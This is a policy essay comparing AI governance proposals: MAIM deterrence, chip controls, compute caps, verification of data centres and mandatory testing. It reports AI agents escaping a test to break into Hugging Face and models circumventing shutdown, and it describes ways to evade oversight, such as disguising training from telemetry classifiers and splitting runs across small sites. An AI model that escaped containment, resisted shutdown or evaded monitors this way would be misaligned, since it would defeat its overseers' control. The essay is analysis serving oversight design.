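The standoff is supposed to end after a period of economic growth and better relations. States could then carry out a slow intelligence recursion together, under shared supervision, and divide the benefits. Hendrycks and his co-authors want to keep the accepted risk of disaster close to three in a million, the limit the physicist Arthur Compton set during the Manhattan Project for the chance that the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Compton's colleagues could calculate that chance from known physics, but Hendrycks and his co-authors don't explain how anyone would calculate the risk from superintelligence.

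### Whether rivals would see the danger in time

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. The essay is by David Abecassis, who later helped draft MIRI's agreement, and it appeared in a MIRI series that does not necessarily represent the whole organization's views. Three of the conditions concern the red line, the act that would provoke a response. A rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, other states must be able to see it cross, and everyone must understand where the line is.

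Abecassis doubts that fully automated AI research meets these conditions. Companies already use AI in research and will probably give it a little more of the work each year, so there may be no clear moment when the line is crossed. A company could also get close without trying, since a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too. Even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and foreign spies know less. If the last stage took only days or weeks, their governments might not have time to react.

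Under the strategy, the threat of sabotage is meant to persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis thinks this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A state could avoid the problem by threatening something unrelated to AI, but few governments would let in inspectors under that kind of blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasters expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave plenty of time for sabotage. They add that a red line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be. Nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable".

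The comparison with the power grid has a weakness. Everyone would notice a national blackout, so the only uncertainty is how the United States would respond. If a company's AI agents stopped waiting for human approval, people outside the company might not notice. Uncertainty about the response can deter a rival, but the rival mostly benefits when it is unclear whether anything has happened.

Abecassis would set the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, which other states can see. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections might one day support earlier red lines. But a ban on large concentrations of chips would prevent advanced AI altogether, and they want development to continue.

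Other critics doubt that governments would be worried enough to act. Hendrycks and Khoja attribute this view to Abecassis and to the analysts Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney. Wildeford and Delaney also question whether either country could get far enough ahead, since Chinese AI was probably only months behind American AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. They add that spying on a rival's technology and preparing to disrupt it is the normal work of intelligence agencies and military hackers. This makes espionage likely, but a president would still need to be very confident in the evidence before ordering an attack on a Chinese data centre.

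### Whether sabotage would stop the project

Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* reaches the conclusion in its title. Abecassis explains why sabotage might only delay a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and save copies as they go, so they can return to the last good one. Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. Chips of different types, spread among several companies, would be even harder to destroy together. He has also seen war games in which the United States and China secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. This slowed both projects without stopping them, though he admits that the sample was small.

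Simple arithmetic shows why a delay might not be enough. Let *G* be the value a government places on winning the race, *L* the additional loss it suffers if a rival sabotages its project, and *s* the probability that sabotage stops the project for good. If staying out of the race is worth zero, a government that cares only about the average outcome will race when

(1 − *s*) × *G* > *s* × *L*

If winning is worth 100 and sabotage costs 10, the government will race unless sabotage has at least a 91 per cent chance of success. If sabotage costs 100, a 50 per cent chance is enough to deter it. So the threat works only if sabotage is almost certain to succeed or the punishment is very severe. Abecassis doubts that states can make sabotage that reliable, and thinks severe punishment would be far more dangerous because it would mean attacking targets unrelated to AI.

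Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organization RAND make a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A government loses its project whether it stops the work itself or a rival sabotages it, so *L* in the formula is close to zero and almost any chance of winning justifies the attempt.

The formula leaves out the risk that the winner loses control of its AI. A government that took this risk seriously would put a much lower value on *G*, perhaps a negative one, and would hesitate even without a threat. A cautious government might also refuse to risk hundreds of billions of dollars on a project that would probably fail. Abecassis accepts that this makes deterrence more plausible, but he points out that fear of a rival can also make leaders more reckless.

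Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. Sabotage would force a determined rival to spend money on protection instead of research. If other states tied their threats to the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, the rival might choose safer ones. A rival that refused all talks and fortified its data centres would also reveal its intentions, making stronger action easier to justify. They hope to hold back dangerous projects "for some years" until governments have something more reliable.

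Hendrycks and his co-authors likewise did not intend the standoff to last for decades. Whether a few years are worth the danger depends on how governments use them, and the strategy leaves that to the inspections and agreements that might follow.

Sabotage also becomes harder if AI needs less hardware. A few enormous data centres now do most frontier training, which gives attackers obvious targets. If developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, there will be many more possible sites. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI-assisted inspections to help at that stage, so the standoff would then depend more on cooperation than it does at first.

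### Whether the conflict would stay small

The ladder begins with measures that a rival might not notice. This limits the risk of war, but it also weakens the warning, because a company that blames its own engineers for a failed training run doesn't learn that anybody objects. Wildeford and Delaney complained that victims might not know who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this doesn't matter, because a developer who expects sabotage from somebody will still be deterred. They are right about the risk to the project, but one government can warn another only if the second knows who sent the warning.

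The critics at RAND worry that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence. Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, fears that a sudden advance could surprise governments and make them panic. Abecassis adds that neither the United States nor China is satisfied with its present position, so each has a reason to seek an advantage rather than preserve a balance. A government may also be reluctant to slow its own country's private companies when it fears falling behind.

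Hendrycks and Khoja accept most of these dangers but blame them on the race to superintelligence, not on MAIM. They argue that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might consider war if it could neither sabotage its rivals' projects nor steal their models. They say agreed steps and open communication would make war less likely. They also reject RAND's description of the threat as "unilateral and coercive" and argue that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor.

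This is persuasive if the only alternative is a race with no rules, but less so as a case against a negotiated halt, which would also address the race. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rivals would not accept a halt until they could detect and stop violations, and that deterrence would give them a reason to build the necessary inspection system. The Cold War offers some support for that order but also shows its danger. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war.

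### Keeping chips and dangerous models from terrorists

Threats work poorly against terrorists, so Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep the means of attack out of terrorists' hands. They want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that named the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Buyers with a good record might be exempt if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would compare the declared stock with what they found, perhaps using tamper-evident cameras, and check that owners had destroyed any chips they reported as broken.

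The chips could help by proving where they are. A server at a known location sends a chip a question, and the chip answers with a secret key that only it holds. No signal travels faster than light, so the server can work out the greatest possible distance:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip that is supposed to be in Singapore answers a server there within 2 milliseconds, it is no more than 300 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but cannot make it seem closer without stealing its key. The method is expected to locate a chip to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is enough in most places to tell which country it is in.

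They also suggest software that would disable a chip in the wrong country, require it to renew its authorization regularly, or stop it from connecting to chips that are not on an approved list. They present all this as a supplement to export controls and expect some smuggling to continue.

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that companies secure model weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, but not try to keep out the best Chinese or American spies. It argues that security at that level could take years, would drive away foreign researchers, and would make rivals suspect a secret bid for dominance. It also calls for an international ban on publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist, because nobody can recall a model once it is public.

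*Superintelligence Strategy* says governments would have to test AI models' safeguards against misuse, since much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is secret. It favors liability over the kind of licensing ControlAI proposes, because good practice changes every year and few agencies have the expertise to keep up. If a terrorist used a model to help build a weapon of mass destruction, the law would presume that the model's developer was partly responsible. The CAIS Action Fund had also chosen duties and liability over licences in California's SB 1047.

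### What the CAIS Action Fund asks of Washington

The CAIS Action Fund turned much of this into requests when the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan in 2025. The fund's *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI* organizes the requests under the paper's three headings.

- For nonproliferation, it wants strict export controls, compulsory location verification on advanced chips, and a system of licences and notifications for the chips those controls cover.
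- For deterrence, it wants better intelligence on foreign AI, cyberweapons that could credibly deter rivals' dangerous projects, and stronger reporting duties for American developers.
- For competitiveness, it wants faster chip production at home, easier immigration for AI experts and secure supplies of drones and robots.

The CAIS Action Fund's standing list, *Action Fund Policy Priorities*, also includes federal money and simpler permits for chip factories, a registry of the most advanced chips, and a public–private foundation to support the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls.

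Hendrycks and colleagues argue for building AI chip factories in the United States because the country depends on Taiwan for these chips. They cite analysts who see at least a 10 per cent chance that China will invade Taiwan within a decade. China also spends about as much on its own chip industry each year as the CHIPS Act provided in total, so an invasion could turn the West's lead in chips into a Chinese one.

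But the strategy also relies on each side being vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the fragile supply of AI hardware as one reason a state could delay a rival's project for months or years. Producing that hardware in American factories would make it harder for China to delay an American project. MAIM could survive, because the factories would not protect American data centres from hackers, but in this case competing successfully weakens the deterrent.

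The Action Fund has also endorsed the Chip Security Act, a bill to require location verification. *Center for AI Safety Action Fund Endorses the Chip Security Act* estimates that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5–7 billion, to China in 2024. The Action Fund recommends the bill partly because location verification works "without kill switches, backdoors, or hardware changes". Its priorities page, however, supports geofencing that makes a chip unusable in an unauthorized country, which is hard to distinguish from a kill switch. With location checks alone, officials would learn that a chip had gone missing. Geofencing would also stop the smuggler from using it, but foreign customers might not want to buy hardware that another government could disable.

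The endorsement also focuses on a different threat from the paper. Hendrycks and colleagues present chip security mainly as protection against terrorists, a goal China might share, and hope China will start tracking its own chips. The Action Fund talks about keeping chips from "our adversaries" and mentions Chinese missile simulations and the surveillance of Uyghurs. Both goals require the same technology, but China is unlikely to cooperate with a system whose main purpose is to deny it chips.

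| Part | MAIM | The Action Fund's chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | No bid for dominance through AI, especially by fully automated research | No export of controlled chips without a licence; advanced chips must verify their location |
| Trigger | A rival's judgement that a project threatens it | The type of chip, its destination and its location |
| Place | Anywhere a rival can reach | Wherever American-controlled chips go |
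| Enforcer | Each rival's spies, hackers and armed forces | The US Commerce Department |
| Exit condition | Better relations, then a slow, jointly supervised recursion | None stated |

The strategy calls for compulsory government tests, but the Action Fund's summary does not propose a testing role for the government's AI institute. The summary suggests that the institute might focus on enforcing export controls instead, and the priorities page calls for it to lead the international network of similar bodies.

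The administration took a different course. According to Transformer's *Trump’s surprisingly OK AI Action Plan*, the July 2025 plan had the institute continue its work on standards and improve the science of testing AI. The plan also endorsed chip export controls and mentioned location verification, which Senator Tom Cotton quickly used to promote the Chip Security Act. A researcher at IAPS, a think tank that had championed location verification, noted that the plan called only for "exploration" of the idea. Several groups had asked for similar measures, so the Action Fund can't take sole credit for the result.

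### After the incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Paul Christiano (2026), a former head of safety at the government's AI institute, argued in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that the attack had followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. He thought developers should probably slow down now.

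CAIS does not seem to have changed its policy in response. The CAIS Action Fund's website still listed its four old priorities on 9 July, but the incident was not yet public then. On 9 September Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, attacked utilitarians at AI companies, who in his view imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. The 2025 strategy had already treated people in the industry who welcomed AI succeeding humanity as a security risk. The essay takes that worry further, but its criticism of the companies' values is not a new demand on governments.

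The Hugging Face attack shows a limit of MAIM. Foreign governments can threaten a company that deliberately starts a dangerous project, but they cannot deter an accident and would probably learn about it too late to stop it. For such accidents, the strategy relies on the developer's own containment and monitoring, supported by government tests and liability. The incident therefore strengthens the case for the domestic half of the programme, which the Action Fund has emphasized less than chips.

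The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in 2024, but achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted an end to export controls. In May 2026 the two presidents agreed to start a new intergovernmental dialogue (Tsinghua CISS, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, 2026). The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both sides to use the September round to explore a slower pace of AI development.

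Neither government seemed ready for that. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* reported in September that Xi Jinping had warned of a loss of control but that Beijing saw calls for a slowdown as an American attempt to stay ahead. President Trump dismissed the warnings about AI and wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

His remark describes the kind of race that MAIM is meant to discourage. Both governments can see the danger and still want to win, so a mutual threat looks more realistic than a voluntary pause. But the strategy depends on each government believing that the other would sabotage a bid for dominance, and a president who talks openly about winning does not seem to expect sabotage.

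Hendrycks and Khoja had recommended talks on red lines a year earlier, so CAIS could welcome the dialogue without changing its position. But a deal to relax US export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments would give up the Action Fund's main request. The Carnegie Endowment opposed any such deal, and the Action Fund does not seem to have commented on it.

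## Limits on computing power

MIRI, ControlAI and the CAIS Action Fund disagree about whether governments should halt AI, ban one kind of it or compete to lead it, but all three want controls on computing power. Unlike data and algorithms, which developers also need but anyone can copy, chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship, house and cool.

Few companies can make AI chips. Besides the firms that design and print the processors, Scher and colleagues point to the makers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Two or three companies dominate that market. Most AI chips also depend on one generation of TSMC's manufacturing process, which probably only two or three plants can run. China is building its own supply chain, so inspectors would have to watch more than these plants. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists facts that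 outsiders can check now or soon, such as how much compute there is, where it is and how it is divided between training and running models.

### Four uses of compute

A cap forbids training runs above a certain size. MIRI's agreement includes one, as did Miotti's 2023 plans. A trigger leaves large runs legal but attaches duties to them, as California's SB 1047 would have done. Tracking means recording where chips are and who uses them, and ControlAI's British draft would require large suppliers to do this. Denial means keeping chips from rivals, which is the aim of the export controls the Action Fund supports.

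A badly chosen number does more harm as a cap than as a trigger. If the number is too low, a trigger makes a harmless company fill in forms, but a cap closes its project. If it is too high, officials relying on a trigger learn about a dangerous model late, but a cap permits the disaster it was meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues therefore chose low limits for their cap.

### The thresholds beside real models

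*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is a draft treaty under which states would prohibit AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they followed safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits.

MIRI's agreement also forbids training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and its monitoring starts at 10²² FLOP. It limits any further training of models that existed before the agreement to 10²³ FLOP.

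The table compares these limits with laws and with real models. Most of the model figures come from *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a MIRI paper. DeepSeek and Meta reported their own figures, while Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, estimated those for GPT-4, GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B.

| Threshold in FLOP | What applies above it | Models between this threshold and the next |
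|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti's treaty: regulation | |
| 10²² | MIRI: monitoring and prior approval | |
| 10²³ | MIRI: ban on further training of existing models | Covenant-72B, 4.8 × 10²³ |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI and Miotti's treaty: ban on training | DeepSeek-V3, 3.3 × 10²⁴; DeepSeek-R1, about 4 × 10²⁴; gpt-oss-120B, about 5 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act: safety evaluations; ControlAI's 2025 proposal: training licence | GPT-4, 2.1 × 10²⁵; Llama 3.1-405B, 3.8 × 10²⁵; GPT-5, 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
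| 10²⁶ | SB 1047 (if training also cost over $100 million), SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act: safety and disclosure duties | None of these |

By 2025 about 30 models had been trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, according to MIRI, and GPT-4 was the first. If Epoch's estimate of GPT-5's training compute is right, the model would have been too small for SB 1047 to cover, but OpenAI would have needed a licence for it under ControlAI's proposal and could not have trained it under MIRI's.

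*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the official summary of Sanders and Casar's bill, proposes to pause "advanced AI development" but gives no FLOP figure. A pause starting at 10²⁵ FLOP would stop training runs on the scale of GPT-4, while one starting at 10²⁶ might have allowed GPT-5.

The proposals also count FLOP differently. Chips can store numbers with 32, 16 or 8 bits, and fewer bits make the arithmetic faster but less exact. An H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Miotti defines FLOP as 32-bit operations, so a company that trained in 16-bit arithmetic could claim that its run contained almost none. MIRI's agreement avoids this problem by counting either the 16-bit equivalent or the total in the format used, whichever is higher.

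### What sixteen chips can do

MIRI would let people keep up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the time that 16 of them need to reach a limit is

time = limit in FLOP ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second)

For 10²² FLOP this gives 625,000 seconds, or about a week. Chips never run at full speed throughout a training run, but Scher and colleagues get the same times by assuming 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' top speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. The table also shows a slower case and the eight-chip limit they think might become necessary.

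| Limit | 16 H100s, full speed | 16 H100s, 40 per cent of full speed | 8 H100s, full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² (approval) | 7 days | 18 days | 14 days |
| 10²³ (further training) | 72 days | 6 months | 5 months |
| 10²⁴ (ban) | 2 years | 5 years | 4 years |

These limits would have little effect on hobbyists. MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so one home computer would need one to three years of constant use to reach even the lowest limit. A well-funded university laboratory owns about sixteen H100s.

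With the same hardware, a determined laboratory could break the approval rule in a week and the limit on further training in ten weeks, without owning enough chips to have to declare them. Scher and colleagues discuss the one-week and two-year figures in their notes, but the ten weeks may matter more, because the limit on further training protects the world against improved versions of public models. The 16-chip rule does little to enforce that limit, so governments would have to rely on whistleblowers and intelligence instead.

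Two years sounds like a long enough wait to deter anyone from reaching 10²⁴. At present it would be, because a competitor who started later with better chips and methods would finish first. Rahman uses an Epoch formula for the longest run that makes sense:

longest run in years = 1 ÷ (*g*ₕ + *g*ₛ + *g*ᵢ)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware, software and investment, each expressed as the natural logarithm of the growth factor. With recent growth rates the answer is about four and a half months. Rahman then asked the agreement's drafters what growth to expect under a halt and settled on 6 per cent a year for hardware, 50 per cent for software and 3 per cent for investment. With those rates the answer is 740 days, slightly longer than 16 H100s need to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a halt that slows everyone else also makes a slow secret project worthwhile.

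### Better training methods

A fixed cap gets looser as training methods improve. Miotti chose 10²⁴ in 2023, and MIRI chose the same figure in 2025. MIRI's drafters cite a threefold gain each year, and at that rate a run of 10²⁴ in 2025 could match one of 9 × 10²⁴ in 2023. Miotti's treaty would account for this by having governments review the thresholds at least once a year.

MIRI's restrictions on research are meant to slow these gains, and in June 2026 MIRI published a paper on how inspectors might check compliance. But even the 50 per cent yearly improvement that Rahman assumes under a halt would compound to a factor of about 58 (1.5¹⁰) over ten years. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then produce what takes almost 6 × 10²⁵ today, close to the estimate for GPT-5. To keep the cap as strict as on the first day, the agreement's technical body would have to lower it to about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, which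 16 H100s can reach in less than two weeks. It would also have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips.

While companies keep making their training runs bigger, efficiency gains matter less for a computing threshold that triggers oversight, because the leading models stay above it. Officials would mainly miss smaller developers who reach the same abilities a few years later with less computation. Their models might still be dangerous, for instance if they could help somebody make a biological weapon.

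### Training across many sites

Training normally needs thousands of chips in one place because the chips constantly exchange data. A family of methods called DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training) reduces this need. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps, then the sites exchange compressed changes, average them and continue training. In theory, a connection of 100 megabits per second, which many homes have, is enough, although links inside a modern data centre are at least 4,000 times faster.

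Rahman simulated a developer who uses such methods to evade MIRI's agreement. Every site stays at or below 16 H100-equivalents, the sites communicate over ordinary internet connections, and the run lasts up to 740 days. The simulator discounts the computation for two kinds of waste:

useful FLOP = FLOP performed × *η* × *χ*

Here *η* is the share of the computation that remains effective when training is split across separate sites, whose copies of the model drift apart between updates. The factor *χ* is a penalty for training a model too small for the amount of computation, which happens because each site has limited memory. The target in the table accounts only for *η*, and the last column includes both.

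| Target in FLOP | Sites | Hardware cost | Useful FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (MIRI's ban) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ (EU AI Act) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ (SB 53) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The last row is less alarming than it looks, because the developer spends $3.8 billion on a model about as good as one an ordinary data centre could train with GPT-4's computation. A company would be unlikely to spend that much to avoid California's disclosure duties. Distributed training is mainly a threat to a cap, since a developer that obeys a cap can't have the model at all.

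MIRI's cap is the cheapest to evade, and the simulation is most reliable at that scale. Covenant-72B, the largest published model trained with these methods, used about half of 10²⁴ FLOP and had 73 billion parameters, compared with 91 billion for the simulated two-site model. The larger results extrapolate much further. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of models of up to 16 billion parameters, then applied them to up to 250 times more copies. Nobody has done the runs in the table, and Rahman warns that the precise values are very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP. The simulator also assumes that the developer never runs out of fresh training data.

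The two-site run would take most of the 740 days. A developer who wanted to finish in six months, before an informant or inspector found the sites, would need several times as many sites.

MIRI's agreement covers training spread across small sites, because it treats chips that are "networked to perform workloads together" as one cluster. Two linked sites of 16 H100s would therefore have to register, but they would be hard to find. Rahman estimates that each site could run on less than 40 megabits per second, below the average speed of an American home connection, and most internet traffic is encrypted. Capping everyone's connection at 10 megabits per second would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run from $31 million to $2.8 billion, but Rahman rejects the idea as politically unacceptable and easy for a rich developer to get around.

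Rahman instead suggests also requiring clusters to register if they have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Some older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, which lets a small site hold a larger model. The change would raise the cost of a secret 10²⁵ run by about half. But it would not affect the two sites that break MIRI's own cap in the simulation, because each has 16 H100s and so exactly 1,280 gigabytes.

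Chip registries and whistleblowers offer better protection. A project spread over hundreds of sites needs hundreds of deliveries and many technicians, any of whom might reveal it. These measures work well against the larger projects in the table but poorly against one that fits in two rooms and could be maintained by a handful of people.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of hardware controls, warns that governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training within a decade if distributed methods keep improving. It also cites a critic, Mueller, who calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and argues that governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure. Rahman's figures, however, suggest that distributed training is so wasteful at the frontier that large data centres keep a strong advantage, though a small group could already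 evade a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Gains after training

Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. MIRI's agreement covers any process that changes a model's weights, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It does not count better prompts or the extra computation a model uses when it reasons for longer before answering.

That extra computation can replace some training, so a developer who uses several times more computation to run a model can get results that would otherwise have needed a larger one. Scher and colleagues see OpenAI's o-series, models trained to reason at length, as an early sign that large training runs may become less important. They think the agreement would probably be sufficient if it began soon, but might not be if governments waited. A cap on training would not remove existing models, so anyone could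 start from the best of them and try to improve their results. The post-training limit reduces that risk if it can be enforced on 16 chips.

### Checking what the chips are doing

In June 2026 MIRI published several papers on how inspectors could tell whether anybody is using monitored chips for training.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, looked for hidden training using nine measurements that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use. None of them reveals the model or its data. Training should be recognizable because learning from a piece of text takes about three times the computation of processing it. The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of chip and taught a classifier program to distinguish training from running models and from other work such as scientific computing.

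The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time, but it wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the legitimate work as training. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 similar legal jobs a day would produce around 300 false alarms. Officials could make the classifier less sensitive, but then it would miss more real training.

Rahman and Tajdari also tried to evade the classifier themselves. Over five rounds they devised 20 ways to disguise training, improved the classifier after each round, and tested it on disguises it had not seen. It detected at least 99.6 per cent of the disguised training that used several chips together. Its lowest detection rates, between 43 and 87 per cent, were against disguises designed by studying the inner workings of an earlier version. A government that adopted the method would therefore have to keep its classifier secret and update it regularly.

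The largest machines in the experiment had eight chips, whereas frontier training uses many thousands. The runs were also short, averaging about three minutes. Above all, the method assumes that the owner cannot falsify the measurements, but a state that controls its own data centre could do so on today's chips. Rahman and Tajdari say inspectors would need tamper-resistant hardware to read the measurements and secure software to transmit them.

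Inspectors could also repeat some of the jobs that operators declare, as MIRI's agreement suggests. If they repeat a random fraction *f* of the declared jobs, the chance of catching someone who has falsified *n* of them is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Repeating one job in a thousand would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching an operator who falsified 3,000 jobs, but less than a 10 per cent chance of catching one who falsified 100.

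This works only if an honest operator's results match the inspector's. On AI chips they often don't, because rounding makes the answer depend on the order of addition. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits gets 100 if it adds 0.4 to 100 twice, rounding each time, but 101 if it adds the two 0.4s together first. A dishonest operator could pass off hidden messages or extra work as rounding differences.

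Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that these differences are mostly predictable. When the type of chip, the software and the number of requests processed together stayed the same, repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results, except in older code that handled some compressed models. The main extra information an operator would have to record is the size of each batch of requests. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, so an inspector would not need the same hardware.

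The program reproduced a full pass through Qwen 3 4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, although most tests covered separate parts of the model. Cankaya has shown that inspectors can check a model being run this way, but has not shown this for training runs. Repeating declared jobs also cannot reveal undeclared ones.

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a wider design that addresses undeclared work and is meant to be quick to install in existing data centres. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong post about the design, devices would tap the network connections, and the operator would store evidence of the chips' work. Inspectors could later demand a random part of that evidence and examine it in a secure environment that showed them only what both sides had agreed to disclose. Neither government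 would have to trust the other's chips. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft and asks specialists to point out its mistakes.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but they would first have to install new hardware and build a data centre that both sides had checked. Scher and colleagues adopt an earlier study's estimate of two to five years for secure monitoring on the chips themselves, and in 2025 they knew of no significant progress since that study. A halt that began before on-chip monitoring was ready would have to rely on on-site inspectors, slow network connections and switching off the power.

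## Mandatory testing and public demonstrations of risk

An inspector can estimate how much computation went into a model by counting chips, but must test the model to learn whether it can hack into a bank. Several proposals would make such tests mandatory. They differ on who does the testing and what happens when the results are unclear.

### Three kinds of duty

A company's new model might break into a simulated corporate network in 2 of 50 attempts. If the law only requires testing and reporting, the company must report that figure to the government but can release the model the next day. Outside testers might write better instructions for the model and succeed 15 times. ControlAI would require the company to show, before running the model at all, that the model will not use forbidden capabilities, including hacking.

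| Duty | Who produces the evidence | If the evidence is unclear | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test and report | The developer | Development continues | The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, with Palisade's additions |
| Outside testing | A government institute or private verifier | Development continues unless officials step in | The FRONTIER Act; Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's strategy |
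| Proof before running | The developer | The model stays switched off | ControlAI's campaign plan |

ControlAI's demand would reverse the burden of proof, as the United States did for medicines in 1962. Until then, a manufacturer could start selling a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the American market only by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the clock. Since 1962 manufacturers have had to wait for approval, so a drug stays off the market while officials are slow or have doubts.

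AI oversight today is closer to the old drug law. According to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that gives the government 30 days to do a preliminary review of the most powerful American models before release. Testing in Britain is still voluntary.

### What Palisade Research asks for

Palisade made its clearest formal request in a comment to the Commerce Department in October 2024. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security had proposed reporting rules for models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. The bureau would have had to ask about the results of any red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and about the protection of model weights. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal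 think tank, the bureau could have asked about almost anything else.

Palisade Research recommended five additions:

- a protected and, if possible, anonymous channel through which employees could tell the bureau that their company's reports were misleading;
- interviews every three months with employees whom the bureau, not the company, would choose;
- forecasts of when the company expected it or others to develop dangerous abilities, such as large-scale hacking or evading human control;
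- a short summary of each report that people without technical training could understand;
- notice within five days of any major advance with imminent implications for national defence.

The first two address the main weakness of self-reporting, that only the developer knows what its tests found. None of the five would let the government stop a model. The bureau had proposed the rule to carry out an order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

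Palisade does not seem to have published a broader platform since then. In its December 2025 appeal to donors, Palisade Research (2025) offered research, public communication and briefings, but named no bill, treaty or licence that it wanted. It had briefed executive branch officials and members of both houses of Congress, partly with other groups' evidence. This included a chart by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, showing that AI systems can complete steadily longer tasks. Palisade describes its mission as helping people and institutions "build the understanding needed to avoid permanent disempowerment by strategic AI agents". It is best understood as a supplier of evidence that has made one detailed reporting proposal.

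Palisade's Jeffrey Ladish has helped to advise the White House, the Defense Department and congressional offices, but his biography doesn't name any policy he recommended to them. Anything he says about a halt or a ban is his own opinion unless Palisade adopts it. Palisade's head of policy, Dave Kasten, earlier helped a British AI policy nonprofit develop its proposals, and he is apparently the davekasten who co-wrote *A Narrow Path*. His co-authorship wouldn't commit Palisade to the plan's 20-year prohibition.

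### What demonstrations can prove

Many officials want proof of danger before they regulate. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) describes a camp that wants to avoid highly committal policy unless the evidence is compelling. Palisade's demonstrations give that camp evidence to examine.

The best-known demonstration is the 2025 finding that some models circumvent shutdown even when told to allow it. Critics doubt that this is strong evidence about real systems. They argue that the models were trying to finish an assigned task and that the prompts left it unclear which instruction took priority, so the behaviour need not involve anything like a wish to survive. In February 2026 Palisade Research reported similar behaviour in a model controlling a robot. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made it less common in simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

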